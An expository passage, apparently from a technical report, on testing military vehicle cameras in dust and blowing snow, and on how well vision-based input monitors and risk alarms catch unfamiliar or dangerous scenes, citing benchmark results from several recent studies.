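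Testers can schedule a severe dust test for a camera by driving a few trucks over dry ground, but the trucks don't reproduce a natural dust storm. The handbook suggests designing for 0.177 grams of dust per cubic meter for items exposed only to natural dust, 1.06 grams near moving vehicles, and 2.19 grams near helicopters over bare ground, about 12 times the natural value. The trucks' plume covers only part of the view and leaves clear sky above it. A natural storm can cover a large area and dim the whole scene, which changes the shadows and colors a model may rely on.

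Blowing snow is harder to imitate because its flux falls steeply with height. In a 25-knot wind, the handbook's 1-percent value is 32 grams per square meter per second at half a meter above the ground and 6.9 at two and a half meters. A camera on a small robot would face nearly five times as much snow as one on the roof of a truck. A machine that blew snow evenly across a test lane would expose the robot to too little snow, the truck to too much, or both.

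### Noticing unfamiliar input

An army that restricts a detector to tested conditions must still notice when those conditions no longer hold, and developers have built software monitors to help. A common type uses a large pretrained vision model to turn each image into a list of numbers. The monitor learns which lists are typical of the detector's training images and raises an alarm when a new list differs too much from them.

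Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared many monitors meant to reject unfamiliar road scenes in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They set each monitor to accept 95 percent of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Results varied widely with the weather. One of the best monitors rejected every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but accepted 34 to 35 percent of images from real rain. A monitor built on a different vision model accepted only 3 percent of real snow images. Testing the first monitor only on artificial rain would have greatly overstated its ability to detect real rain.

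They also checked whether unfamiliar images were the ones that caused errors. Networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes, labeled images from Indian roads, and the researchers discarded the least familiar images first. These are the scores of one network:

| Share of Indian images kept | mIoU |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 44.7% |
| 50% | 46.9% |
| 25% | 49.4% |

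The monitor identified harder images, but discarding three-quarters of them raised the score by only about six points. A patrol would soon stop using a detector that switched off that often.

A detector can also fail on images that look ordinary. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares ways to predict when a detector will miss a person. On familiar kinds of photographs, three standard novelty monitors scored between 52.5 and 54.3, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The paper's own monitor scored 92.9 because it was trained on examples of the detector's successes and misses.

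When the monitor rejected images it classified as unsafe, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the remaining images, up from 64.3 percent without a monitor. In rain, snow and fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. The monitor is also a trained model, and it seems to have been much less useful in the weather where an army would need it most.

Kang and Seo built an alarm that detects danger instead of novelty, since a robot can be safe on unfamiliar ground and at risk on familiar ground. Three people watched recordings of a small off-road robot and marked the moment when continuing became unsafe, usually before the operator took over. Kang and Seo trained the alarm to predict that moment from the camera image, the planned path and the speed. It sounds only after the predicted risk has stayed high for a while, so a single odd frame doesn't set it off.

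At five sites left out of training, the alarm caught 85 of 142 dangerous events, a large improvement on the 26 caught by the best of nine other methods. In 64 of the 85 cases, it sounded more than two seconds before the operator took over. It still missed 40 percent of the events, and some hazards, such as a ditch behind a crest, weren't visible to the robot's low camera. The researchers also allowed ten false alarms an hour, or one every six minutes, which is too often for a convoy to stop and check, though a slow robot could.

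Systems that keep learning in use should learn from new weather but not from objects they can't identify. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested several methods on artificially degraded photographs and found that the methods filtered out unknown objects only imperfectly before updating themselves. A vehicle using one of these methods in a snowstorm might adapt to the snow but also learn something false from an unfamiliar enemy vehicle.

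Monitors are therefore too unreliable to be the only safeguard, and crews still need limits they can check by eye. But even an unreliable monitor could help testers collect images of rare conditions. Trucks in ordinary service could carry a monitor that saves the raw images whenever it raises an alarm, along with a small random sample from the rest of the time to show what it missed. A false alarm would take up only some storage and a few minutes of someone's time, and a crew that drove into ice fog on a routine trip would bring back images that a two-week campaign might have missed.
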